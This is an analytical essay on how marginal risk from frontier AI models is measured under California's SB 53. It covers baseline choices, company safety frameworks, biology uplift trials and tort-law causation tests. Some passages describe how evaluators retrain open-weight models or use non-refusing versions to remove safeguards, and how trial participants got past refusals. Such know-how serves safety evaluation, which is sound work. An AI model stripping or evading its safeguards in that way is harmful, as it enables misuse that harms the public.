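If most studies fall short, lawmakers have to decide what to do in the meantime. Casado (2024), a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* that they should not go beyond existing rules until they understand the marginal risks of AI "relative to existing computer systems". He pointed out that decades of rules for computer systems already apply to AI, and thought the discussion still consisted largely of research questions and hypotheticals.

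Casado worried that bad rules can do damage. He gave the example of proposals to put backdoors in encryption, which might have weakened security. He also described two alarms he considered false. Many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models had since been in use for years with little effect on security threats. Others had predicted that deepfakes would distort the 2024 presidential election, but he had seen no meaningful example. Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias". His firm, a16z, asks in *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It’s Used* that any new laws clearly define marginal risks.

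His definition of marginal risk is narrower than the usual one. He reserves the term for "a new class of risk" that requires a fundamental change in policy, as internet worms once did. Fake sexual images would probably not qualify, because they are an old problem that has become worse. Kapoor and colleagues count any increase in risk, and they rated the increase for fake sexual images as considerable. Two people could agree that policy should be based on marginal risk and still disagree about those images because they define the term differently.

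Casado also uses a different baseline from the one B's developer might prefer, because he compares AI as a whole with earlier computer systems. In the invented case, the chance of success is 7% with both models and 2% with neither, a difference of 5 percentage points. A legislature needs this figure because it can write one rule that covers both developers. B's developer controls only B and may reasonably be interested in the 1 point that B adds to A. But that 1 point doesn't show that AI needs no new law, because it excludes what A already adds.

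*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Casado and replies that his argument fits some rules better than others. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, such as by banning certain releases. *Process* regulation governs how they do it, such as by requiring them to register a model or report on its risks. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to delay substantive rules. They draw the opposite conclusion about process rules, because these usually cost much less and produce the missing evidence.

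Casper and colleagues also doubt that the evidence will appear if governments wait. AI companies hold much of it, and lawyers commonly warn companies against writing down dangers that an opponent could later use in court. A company that carefully measured its model's marginal risk might create evidence against itself. They also compare calls for more evidence to the delaying tactics of tobacco companies. This is a weaker point, because an argument can be sound even if it suits the person making it.

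On this reasoning, Casado's argument is stronger against SB 1047, which would have prohibited some releases, than against SB 53, which mostly requires companies to assess, publish and report. Casper and colleagues' reply seems right about laws like SB 53, but reports are useful evidence of marginal risk only if readers know the baseline. Otherwise, ten developers could all comply with SB 53 and publish results that readers can't compare.

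### What each baseline leaves out

B's developer can choose from at least six baselines. Comparing B with no digital help shows how hard the task is for people who rely on their own knowledge. This comparison makes B look very dangerous, because it attributes to B everything a search engine could have supplied. Few attackers lack an internet connection, so the result is a poor measure of B's effect on the world. The comparison is more useful for checking whether a study's participants could already do the task unaided.

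Williams and colleagues also list a "human" baseline, which compares the model's own performance on a task with a person's. This comparison could show that B answers virology questions better than a virologist, but not that a novice who asks B for help would succeed.

Search engines and textbooks are the usual baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* reports that studies of help with weapons or cyberattacks typically compare a model's output with what people could find through an internet search. This comparison shows how much B can help someone who has no other model, and it comes closest to SB 53's exclusion for public information. However, it leaves out A, and the baseline shifts as the web changes and people post models' answers there.

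A developer can prevent that drift by fixing the tools at a particular date. Every model is then compared with the same tools, so the results show how far AI has advanced since that date. But the date alone doesn't identify the tools. Williams and colleagues describe a 2023 baseline as including the models available in 2023, whereas Chen and Alaga's *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* uses 2023-level technology as an example of a world without modern AI systems. Microsoft's Bing Chat and Meta's first LLaMA model both appeared early that year, so the two descriptions could give different results. Recreating the tools of an earlier date is also difficult because companies regularly retire closed models.

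Some researchers reconstruct a world without AI from records instead. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk in a scenario without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert advice, and then estimates how much the models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes a similar approach to cyberattacks such as phishing and ransomware, comparing a baseline with no significant use of AI to a scenario in which every attacker makes full use of it. The difference in risk is the effect of AI as a whole, like the 5 points in the invented case. But some of the criminals in recent incident reports may already have used AI, which would make the baseline too high and the estimate of added risk too low.

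Using the developer's own previous model as the baseline shows what an upgrade changes. Williams and colleagues give the example of Britain's AI Safety Institute, which evaluated an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. The developer usually has full access to both versions, so the comparison is relatively easy. If it withdraws the old model when it releases the new one, it can also subtract one result from the other, because users won't have both. But the old model may have been dangerous too, and this baseline treats all of that danger as normal.

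Comparing B with open-weight models shows what B adds to the help that will remain available whatever companies or governments do, since nobody can recall those models. Their safeguards are also easy to remove, so the developer can reasonably test the models without refusals. However, attackers need some expertise and computing power to run such a model themselves, and comparing test scores doesn't account for either.

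The comparison can also run in the opposite direction, with a new open-weight model measured against closed ones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends this, and reserves the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones. It considers the added risk minimal if the new model only replicates capabilities that are already "cheap and accessible elsewhere". A closed model may have capabilities that attackers can't easily access. For example, it may be able to explain how to culture a virus but refuse to, and its developer can ban users who keep asking. An open model with the same capability would then add considerably to what an attacker could do, even if the two models scored the same on every test.

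Finally, B's developer can include all available models in the baseline. This gives the 1-point figure, which measures what withholding B alone would prevent but leaves out the risk that the developers create together.

A reply to the LessWrong post *Marginal risk is BS* imagines three developers who each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligent AI. Each developer, if it succeeds, has a 10% chance of making the AI safe, and the first to succeed decides everyone's fate. The chance that at least one succeeds is 99.2%, so the chance of catastrophe is 0.992 × 0.9, or about 89%. With two developers it would be about 86%. Each developer can therefore correctly claim to add less than 3 percentage points to the risk, even though catastrophe is very likely. *Marginal risk is BS* objects to marginal risk as an institution because it "justifies unacceptable risk-taking". The example supports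 that objection where developers use the figure to decide whether to proceed, but the figure is still a valid measure of how much one developer could reduce the risk by stopping.

### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

Chen and Alaga reduce the choice to two types of baseline. A *pre-AI* baseline, such as search engines and textbooks, includes no modern AI systems. A *post-AI* baseline includes "the most risk-enabling models already available", so the most dangerous model on the market sets the baseline even if every other developer has been careful. A baseline of only open-weight models is also post-AI, but it is incomplete if a closed model would help attackers more.

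Chen and Alaga reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they did not consistently specify which type of baseline they used. A report that B "does not significantly increase risk" might therefore mean only that B adds little to A. Chen and Alaga recommend that developers state which baseline they use. This would take almost no effort and would at least let readers tell which results were comparable.

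The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar choice between static standards, which a company sets at one date and never adjusts, and what it calls marginal risk assessments. Its terms can mislead, because a comparison with 2023 also measures marginal risk in the ordinary sense. By "marginal" the Forum means a baseline that moves as new tools and models appear. It accepts that static standards are clear and consistent, but gives three objections to them:

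- They could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals take fewer precautions.
- Companies may be unable to keep to them without standards for the whole industry.
- Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

The last objection concerns measurement, and a developer can largely meet it. Suppose laboratory equipment has become cheaper since 2023. If people who use B and today's equipment do better than people did in 2023, some of the improvement comes from the equipment. The developer can keep this effect out of the comparison by giving two groups today's equipment and withholding only modern AI from one.

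The other two objections are about what a company should do with the result. They may be reasons to relax a safeguard, but not to report that B adds 1 point when it adds 4.5 to what people could do without AI. B's developer can publish both figures and explain which one it relied on in deciding to release B. The Forum has the opposite concern, that many small increases will add up under a moving baseline.

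### How companies word the comparison

A few words in a safety framework can change what a model is compared with, as the table shows for six companies. Companies revise these documents often, so the table gives each version's date. The entries for Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe their 2025 versions, which may have since been revised. The last column covers whether model A, released in 2024 in this example, would be part of the comparison for model B.

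| Company and version | What the model is compared with | Does model A count? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2025 | Whether the model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | Yes |
| Meta, 2026 | Whether it would "substantially contribute" to one | Depends on the baseline for uplift |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Tools and information currently available, including open-weight models | Yes if it is open-weight, and probably if not |
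| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Unclear |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A fixed 2023 baseline, for the first assessment of risk | No, for that assessment |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | For security levels, similar public models with weaker security | Yes, if it is similar and less secure |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | For safeguards, similar models from other developers | Yes, when choosing safeguards |

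Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* set the hardest threshold to meet, because a model must uniquely enable an attack to reach it. The Frontier Model Forum describes Meta's approach as concerned with outcomes that people could not already achieve with existing tools, including other frontier models. If two models can each give attackers everything they need, neither uniquely enables the attack, so neither would reach the threshold. As the number of dangerous models grows, it becomes harder for any one of them to do so.

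Meta has since renamed the document the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and changed the test. Its thresholds now depend on whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. This resembles California's substantial-factor test and SB 53's "materially contribute", whereas the old wording was closer to but-for cause. B could substantially contribute to an attack that A would also have made possible. For weapons, however, the new thresholds depend on how much uplift a model provides, which has to be measured against a baseline. If Meta includes A in that baseline, the new wording may give much the same result as the old.

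Microsoft's wording expressly includes open-weight models among the tools already available, a point the others leave open. Amazon's is harder to apply. Its example of internet search suggests a pre-AI baseline, but Williams and colleagues think that "existing tools" might include other models. A developer using Amazon's wording could therefore defend either 4.5 points or 1 point for model B.

Anthropic's 2025 policy first compared the model with a fixed 2023 baseline, before taking safeguards into account. Other companies' models could be considered later, when Anthropic decided which safeguards to require. The advantage of this order is that a rival's release can't change the finding about what the model can do. Google DeepMind's September 2025 policy also allowed comparisons with other public models, but for setting the level of security around its own model.

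OpenAI makes a similar separation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability counts under the company's rules only if the danger from it meets five criteria, including novelty. The novelty criterion applies to kinds of capability, not to individual models, so A's release doesn't obviously make the danger from B less novel. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers other developers' models separately, under "Marginal risk" in the part on safeguards.

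In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is its official framework under SB 53. The company says the Preparedness Framework is still "the foundation" of its approach, and it was applying that framework's thresholds to Astra in August. But California may find it harder to enforce a promise about baselines that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, because SB 53's penalty for breaking a framework applies to the one published under the act.

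### Whose baseline it is

All of these wordings refer to tools, models or information, but the same tools are more useful to some people than to others. "Search engines and textbooks" is therefore a different baseline for different people. It overstates what is available to a novice, who would find most of the material too difficult to use, and leaves out a virologist's colleagues, specialist software and years of laboratory practice.

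Suppose, for example, that B raises a virologist's chance of success from 30% to 32%, and a novice's from 0.1% to 2.1%. Each gains 2 percentage points, but the novice's chance is now 21 times as high, while the virologist's is only about 1.07 times as high. If virologists make 10 attempts and novices make 200, B adds 0.2 expected successes among the virologists and 4 among the novices. A developer that tested B only with virologists would correctly report a gain of 2 points, but could miss that most of the added harm comes from novices.

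A post-AI baseline can also differ between people on the same day. Suppose A is an open-weight model that refuses dangerous questions until somebody removes its safeguards. A skilled group can do that in an afternoon and run A on its own machines, so B may add little for them. A novice who can't install A still has only search engines and textbooks. If B is a website that answers in plain English, the novice gets nearly the full 4.5 points from it, even though A is free to download.

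Developers distinguish between attackers to some extent. The Frontier Model Forum gives examples of low- and moderate-skilled people making known chemical weapons, and highly skilled people developing new biological ones. Meta's 2025 framework considered both state and non-state attackers and separated high-skill from low-skill scenarios. Readers can use these details to see whose starting point the company had in mind, but few companies publish them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed twelve companies and found that only Meta and xAI had published concrete threat scenarios or explained how a model could lead to harm.

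## How trials measure what a model adds

Once a developer has chosen a baseline and decided whose abilities it is worried about, it can measure what a model adds with an *uplift trial*, which works much like a drug trial. Suppose B's developer wants to know how much B helps novices. It recruits a few hundred people without laboratory training and randomly assigns each of them to one of two groups. The control group gets the baseline tools, such as search engines and textbooks, and the treatment group gets the same tools plus B. The assignment has to be random because people who choose to use AI may, for example, already be better at finding things out, and some of their own skill would then look like help from B.

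The developer can't ask anyone to make a weapon, so both groups work on a *proxy task*, a safer exercise that needs some of the same skills. Experts then score the results without knowing which group produced them. The participants know which group they are in, since there is no placebo for a chatbot. The estimated uplift is the difference between the groups' success rates or average scores.

The control group sets the baseline, which includes only what the organisers let its members use. The developer would have to give A to both groups to get the 1-point figure for B instead of the 4.5-point one. None of the trials described below gave the control group an AI model.

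### The trials of early 2024

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of GPT-4 with 100 people. Half were biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. In each half, 25 people had only the internet and 25 also had GPT-4. Everyone answered five written questions about different stages of creating a biological threat, and outside experts graded the answers blind.

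On a ten-point accuracy scale, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift". None of the differences was statistically significant after a correction for testing many outcomes at once. Without such a correction, a researcher who makes twenty comparisons at the usual 5% level should expect about one to look significant by chance, but the correction also makes real effects easier to miss. OpenAI acknowledged that the accuracy result would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy, and that in a safety test, missing a danger may do far more harm than raising a false alarm.

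The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published its own trial in the same month. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND had 15 teams plan biological attacks, some with the internet alone and some also with language models from the summer of 2023. RAND found no significant difference in the viability of the plans.

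RAND concluded that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought this might overstate the results, because RAND had tested only whether people could produce a plan. The trial also had just 15 teams split between its two conditions, so only a very large difference would have stood out from the ordinary variation between teams.

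### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative trial on practical work, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The trial recruited 153 people with little or no experience of laboratory biology, most of them undergraduates. They came to a laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

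Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used unrelated, low-risk materials, so completing them did not produce anything dangerous. The organisers gave safety training and stated the goals but provided no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Two couriers collected and shuffled the samples so that the staff who assessed them couldn't tell who had used AI.

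The main measure, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting novices' success rate to roughly a quarter or multiplying it by roughly 2.6.

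Other measures looked better for the models. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the controls, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The same comparison was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. The model group also finished that task about six days sooner on average. The researchers tracked 22 intermediate steps across the four main tasks, and for 21 of them, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the model group.

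Because so few people completed the core sequence, Hong and colleagues also combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The main result's interval has the same upper limit by coincidence, but it measures something different.) The analysis puts the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%. These results call for some caution because the researchers chose the analysis after the trial and the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. The estimate is also for a single task, while an attacker needs to complete the whole sequence.

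In the chat records, participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but the models frequently gave them wrong sequences and reagents for assembling pieces of DNA. This may help explain why the gain was modest, since a novice often can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second week and the eighth, the control group became more confident that AI would have helped them, and the group with AI became less confident that it did.

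The trial can't show what any one company's models added, which makes it less useful to a developer assessing a single model. The treatment group had models from three companies and received new ones as they came out, so the trial compared the leading AI of mid-2025 as a whole with the internet. In the invented case, this corresponds to the 5 points between having both models and having neither.

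### What a trial of this size could miss

"No significant difference" means only that, if the model had no effect, chance could fairly easily have produced a gap at least as large as the one observed. People often misread it as "no difference". Whether the result is reassuring depends on the smallest effect the trial could have detected.

In the laboratory trial, five of the 76 controls completed the core tasks. Under the test that Hong and colleagues used, the difference would have been significant only if at least 13 of the 77 people with models had succeeded, a rate of 16.9%, or about 2.6 times that of the controls. If 12 had succeeded, their rate would have been 15.6%, more than double that of the controls, and the headline finding would still have been no significant difference.

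The *power* of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the controls and 40.4% of the model group would succeed. Both groups did much worse. The researchers calculated that, with the controls' actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% to detect a tripling. Doubling the odds would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%, and a trial like this one would fail to detect that effect nearly two times in three. For a 90% chance of detecting an effect, the true success rate with AI would have to be roughly a quarter, or nearly four times the controls' rate.

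The choice of baseline makes this problem better or worse. Suppose B's developer wants an 80% chance of detecting B's effect, using the same standard of significance. If the baseline is search engines and textbooks, B raises the chance of success from 2% to 6.5%, and the trial needs roughly 250 people in each group. If the baseline also includes A, B raises the chance from 6% to 7%, and the trial needs about 7,500 in each. So a developer that gives A to both groups and recruits a few hundred people will very probably find no significant difference, and the same would be true if B's effect were twice as large.

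A better way to report a trial is to give the largest effect it doesn't rule out. For the laboratory trial, that is about 2.6 times the baseline rate for the core sequence. A developer could give the equivalent figure for its own model in the summaries that SB 53 requires, and readers could then judge whether an effect of that size would worry them.

Even an accurate estimate of uplift leaves the number of attempts and the harm per success unknown. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to convert several companies' differing thresholds into common numerical limits on expected harm. They produced an illustrative calculation for cyberattacks but found the evidence on biological risk too limited to support a number.

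### Computer tasks give larger effects

A trial that used similar models but no laboratory produced a much more alarming result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it. The researchers describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds, and the ratio of the accuracies is about 3.4. Experts using the internet had also answered four of the question sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

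The most obvious explanation for the gap between the two trials is that written questions test what language models do best. A model can correctly answer a question about a failed experiment, but it can't do the physical lab work. Hong and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and warn that strong scores on written tests may overstate how much a model helps a novice in the lab. The trials' designs may also explain part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues had only 57 participants, and the ten who did most of the written questions alternated between working with and without AI in an order that was not randomized.

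One of their tasks illustrates how the measured benefit of AI depends on what the controls have. In a long virology exercise, the organisers gave every participant the key scientific paper. The controls then scored 0.582 and the people with AI 0.534, so the advantage disappeared. Zhang and colleagues suspect that much of AI's value would have come from finding that paper. The evidence is weak, because the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. But it makes sense that a model adds less for someone who already has the best source, and a baseline of "internet access" can cover both that person and someone who never finds the paper.

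### Trials that developers run themselves

Developers also run trials on their own models. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift in tasks about acquiring biological weapons, and that this result contributed to a stricter safety designation for Claude Opus 4. They also criticize earlier uplift studies for being extremely small, some with 8 to 10 participants.

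In a far larger trial at Amazon, Gupta and colleagues tested an unreleased model with more than 500 non-experts. Participants wrote plans for attacks in fictional scenarios involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. One group used an ordinary search engine, and another had the model from the start. A third group wrote a plan with the search engine on one day and revised it with the model on another. Experts scored the plans for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success without knowing which ones involved the model.

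Amazon defined "material uplift" beforehand. On at least one measure, the improvement had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, both for plans that people wrote from scratch with the model and for plans they revised with it. Only the radiological domain met this standard. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters, repeated the test, and reported that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

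Setting the rule in advance is a strength, because a developer can't change it after seeing an unwelcome result. However, nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement in the revised plans may have come from a second day's work. Requiring both kinds of improvement partly protects against this, but a model could then greatly help people starting from nothing and still not count under the rule if it did little for those who already had a plan.

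The 10% requirement means 10 percentage points when applied to a likelihood of success, so it is harder to defend where success is rare. B raises a group's chance from 2% to 6.5%, more than tripling it, but this would not count as material uplift even against a baseline of search engines and textbooks. If the baseline also includes A, B has no chance of meeting the requirement. The rule works better for tasks that people have a fair chance of completing without the model.

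Amazon's experts also judged whether the model taught at the level of an experienced instructor with a PhD. They thought it did in 19% of the biological cases and 69% of the chemical ones, although neither domain showed material uplift. SB 53 requires both "expert-level assistance" with a weapon and a material contribution to the harm, and a model can apparently provide the assistance without making people's plans measurably better than a search engine would.

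### gpt-oss and the other open-weight models

OpenAI used other AI models as the baseline when it was deciding whether to release gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the work. It compared the models' test scores and did not measure what a person could do with the models, so it was not an uplift trial.

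An attacker can retrain an open-weight model, so the researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing dangerous requests, then trained it further on biology problems with a web browser. This imitated an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. They compared the result with three open-weight models already available (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model.

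The retrained gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open-weight models in biology, usually by a small margin. On most of the tests, another open-weight model scored about as well as gpt-oss without the extra training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing it might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

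The conclusion depends on the baseline. The study shows that gpt-oss added little to what other open-weight models could already do, but not that it would add little for a novice with a search engine. Some of the scores suggest otherwise. On one written test, the retrained model did better than human experts. If the three rival models had not existed, OpenAI could have obtained the same scores for gpt-oss and would have had no grounds for calling its marginal risk minimal.

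Using o3 as the baseline makes gpt-oss look even safer, since o3 scored higher on almost every biology test that OpenAI ran itself. But the researchers used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to approximate what a clever attacker might extract from the public version. The scores also don't reflect that OpenAI can ban a user of o3 but can't recall gpt-oss.

The comparison with the other open-weight models was also uneven, because only gpt-oss received the extra training. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore underestimated the other models. This supports their conclusion, since giving those models the same training would have narrowed gpt-oss's lead. Two other results weaken it. On a new test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols, gpt-oss beat all three of the other models by a statistically significant margin, even without the extra training. And when an outside organisation,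 SecureBio, ran four more tests, the retrained model scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, while Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking were released too late to be included.

### What distorts the baseline

Even trials that all claim to compare AI with "the internet" differ in what each group actually had.

| Trial | Control group's tools | Safeguards on the models | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Internet, with disqualification for using AI | Off for experts, on for students | Written answers |
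| Hong and colleagues | Internet, with a firewall against AI tools | Safety classifiers off | Laboratory work |
| Zhang and colleagues | Internet, without AI summaries in search | On | Written answers and programming |
| Gupta and colleagues | Internet, through an ordinary search engine | Test took place before Amazon added safeguards | Written plans |

**AI in the control group.** Search engines now often put an AI-written answer above the links, so a control who merely searches the web may be using a language model. Zhang and colleagues told their controls to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves these answers out. Hong and colleagues blocked them with firewalls, which can't remove AI-written text from ordinary web pages, and 4 of the 76 controls still admitted to occasionally using AI. Excluding those four didn't change the conclusions, but wider use could matter. If a fifth of the controls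 in a trial of B secretly used B, the controls' average chance of success would rise from 2% to 2.9%, and the measured gain would fall from 4.5 points to 3.6.

An attacker who is better at questioning a model than the participants were could gain more than the averages in these trials suggest. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, the models often scored higher by themselves than novices did with their help. The evidence on whether practice helps is limited. About half the students in OpenAI's trial used language models every day, while very few of the experts did. OpenAI found no effect of prior experience on accuracy, but its groups were too small to settle the matter. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in using AI. Heavier use of the models still didn't predict success at growing cells, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for analysis. Past use can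 also affect the control group, because participants who learned biology from a chatbot before the trial still know it when they work without one.

A careful trial takes so long that the models it tests are out of date when the results appear. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. They caution against using it to estimate the worst that frontier models could do, and point to newer systems built for biology that make fewer errors with DNA sequences, which their participants struggled with. A developer that wanted this kind of evidence about a new model would have to delay the release for months or rely on a trial of an older one.

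A trial with safeguards on measures what ordinary users can get from a model, while a trial with safeguards off measures what the model could contribute if someone got past them, which is the relevant figure for an open-weight model. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, the experts had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions, and the students had the public version, which refused something in about 10% of their conversations. The experts gained more, but nobody can tell how much of that came from their expertise and how much from the missing refusals. Zhang and colleagues left safeguards on and report that 89.6% of the people with AI gave no indication of difficulty in getting past them. That is worrying, although some participants may have had difficulty without mentioning it.

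Trials based on written plans don't test what can go wrong when someone tries to carry them out. The laboratory trial included much more of the work, but its participants had a fully equipped laboratory and never had to obtain materials or connect the separate tasks into one project. These omissions could bias the results in either direction, because a model might be useless for the missing steps or might be most useful there. OpenAI's participants found that even without AI, detailed information about dangerous agents was easier to locate than the researchers had expected. OpenAI inferred that a lack of laboratory access and practical expertise was more likely to stop attackers than a lack of information. If so, a trial that tests only access to information measures help with a part of the work that wasn't holding attackers back.

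## From measured uplift to a finding of material contribution

A trial of model B produces a number, but under SB 53 its developer needs a yes-or-no answer to whether there is a foreseeable and material risk that deploying B will materially contribute to a catastrophe. Courts face a similar problem in lawsuits over drugs and chemicals. A study may show that a product makes a disease more common, and a jury must then decide whether the product caused one person's illness.

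### The attributable fraction

Epidemiologists, who study disease in populations, start with the *relative risk* (RR), which is the risk with an exposure divided by the risk without it. From this they calculate the *attributable fraction*, the share of cases among exposed people that exceeds what the baseline would have produced:

*attributable fraction = (RR − 1) / RR*

For B, the exposure is access to the model and a case is a successful attack. With search engines and textbooks as the baseline, B raises the number of successes in 1,000 attempts from 20 to 65. RR is 3.25 and the fraction is 2.25/3.25, or 69%, which equals the 45 extra successes divided by the total of 65. If model A is already available, B raises the number from 60 to 70. RR is about 1.17, and the fraction is 10/70, or 14%.

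The formula uses a ratio, so the unknown numbers of attempts and deaths cancel out unless B's release changes them. In the earlier example of a release that led to a second attempt, expected deaths rose from 60 to 140, which gives an RR of 2.33 instead of 1.17. A trial can't detect this effect, because the organisers decide how many people attempt the task.

### The doubling rule

When RR is exactly 2, the fraction is 50%. A civil claimant usually has to show that causation is more likely than not, so some American courts look for an RR above 2 when the evidence is statistical. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), families blamed birth defects on Bendectin, a drug the mothers had taken during pregnancy. A federal appeals court held that the studies had to show the defects were more than twice as likely in children whose mothers took the drug, according to Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators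 on the Use of Relative Risks*, a lawyer's list of such rulings. The court was applying California tort law, according to a summary in Environmental Law Reporter (1995).

A California appeal court used the same rule in *Cooper v. Takeda* (2015). Jack Cooper blamed his bladder cancer on Actos, a diabetes drug, and a jury awarded him $5 million. His expert relied on studies with hazard ratios from 2.54 to 6.97. A hazard ratio is a form of relative risk that compares rates over time. In a passage that Schachtman Law quotes, the court explained that such studies can help prove that a product was more likely than not responsible when the relative risk is above 2. The formula converts 2.54 and 6.97 into fractions of 61% and 86%.

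The *Cooper* jury also found that the company's failure to warn was a substantial factor in the harm, according to the opinion published by the law firm Lewis Brisbois. The doubling rule concerns how sure a court must be that the product contributed to the harm at all, so it doesn't raise California's low threshold for how large a substantial factor must be.

### Cases that would have happened later

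The fraction counts only the cases that would not have occurred without the exposure, but the exposure may have helped to cause many more. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, give the example of military personnel exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Over the next 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, including six in the last five years. If the radiation brought every case forward by five years, the last six would otherwise have occurred after the 20-year period. The fraction is therefore 6 in 24, or 25%, even though the radiation contributed to all 24 cases.

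Alternatively, the radiation might have caused mutations that led to leukaemia in six people and had no effect on the other 18. The fraction is still 25%, but the radiation contributed to only six cases. Even a perfect comparison group would not show which explanation is true. Researchers would need to know how radiation causes the disease.

The fraction is therefore better understood as a minimum. *Epidemiological evidence in law* (Broadbent, 2015) makes this point about a South Korean ruling on smoking. If smokers are 20 times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer, the probability that smoking caused a typical smoker's cancer is at least 95%. If RR is below 2, the minimum is below 50%, but the true probability may still exceed 50%. *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose* (Greenland, 1999) calls equating the fraction with the probability of causation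 one of the most common errors that expert witnesses and advisers make.

The courts' rule can partly survive this objection, because the claimant has the burden of proof and showing only that the probability is at least 30% doesn't show that it is above 50%. But the rule gives a company no grounds for claiming that its product probably wasn't a cause.

For B, the difference can be large even with A in the baseline. In the earlier forecast, attackers got a vital step from B in 40 of the 70 successful attacks, but they could have got it from A in 30 of those. The attributable fraction is therefore 14%, although B contributed to 57% of the successes.

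Bad advice can also make the fraction too low. Suppose B misleads five groups that would have succeeded with A alone. If there are still 70 successes in total, B must have made the difference in 15 of them, or 21%. The formula still gives 14%, because the five failures offset five of those 15 successes.

### Applying the formula to the laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues estimated from their laboratory trial that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, which gives an attributable fraction of 0.4/1.4, or 29%.

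The 95% interval around that estimate ran from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end gives a fraction of 62%. The lower end gives a negative number, which can't be a share of cases and would mean that AI prevented successes. The trial therefore can't settle whether AI meets the doubling rule even for a single task. Assuming a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the interval implies a probability of roughly 13% that AI at least doubles a novice's chance of success.

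These figures shouldn't be read as shares of attacks, because an attack needs a whole series of tasks, and AI's effect on the series could be larger or smaller than 1.4. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.7, for a fraction of 64%. But the trial measured a ratio below 1 for its three core tasks together, and 2.7 is slightly above the top of that result's interval. If attackers can't obtain a necessary material, AI's help with the other tasks produces no extra attacks.

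The 29% also describes the contribution of AI as a whole, not of any single model such as B.

### Why SB 53 need not require a doubling

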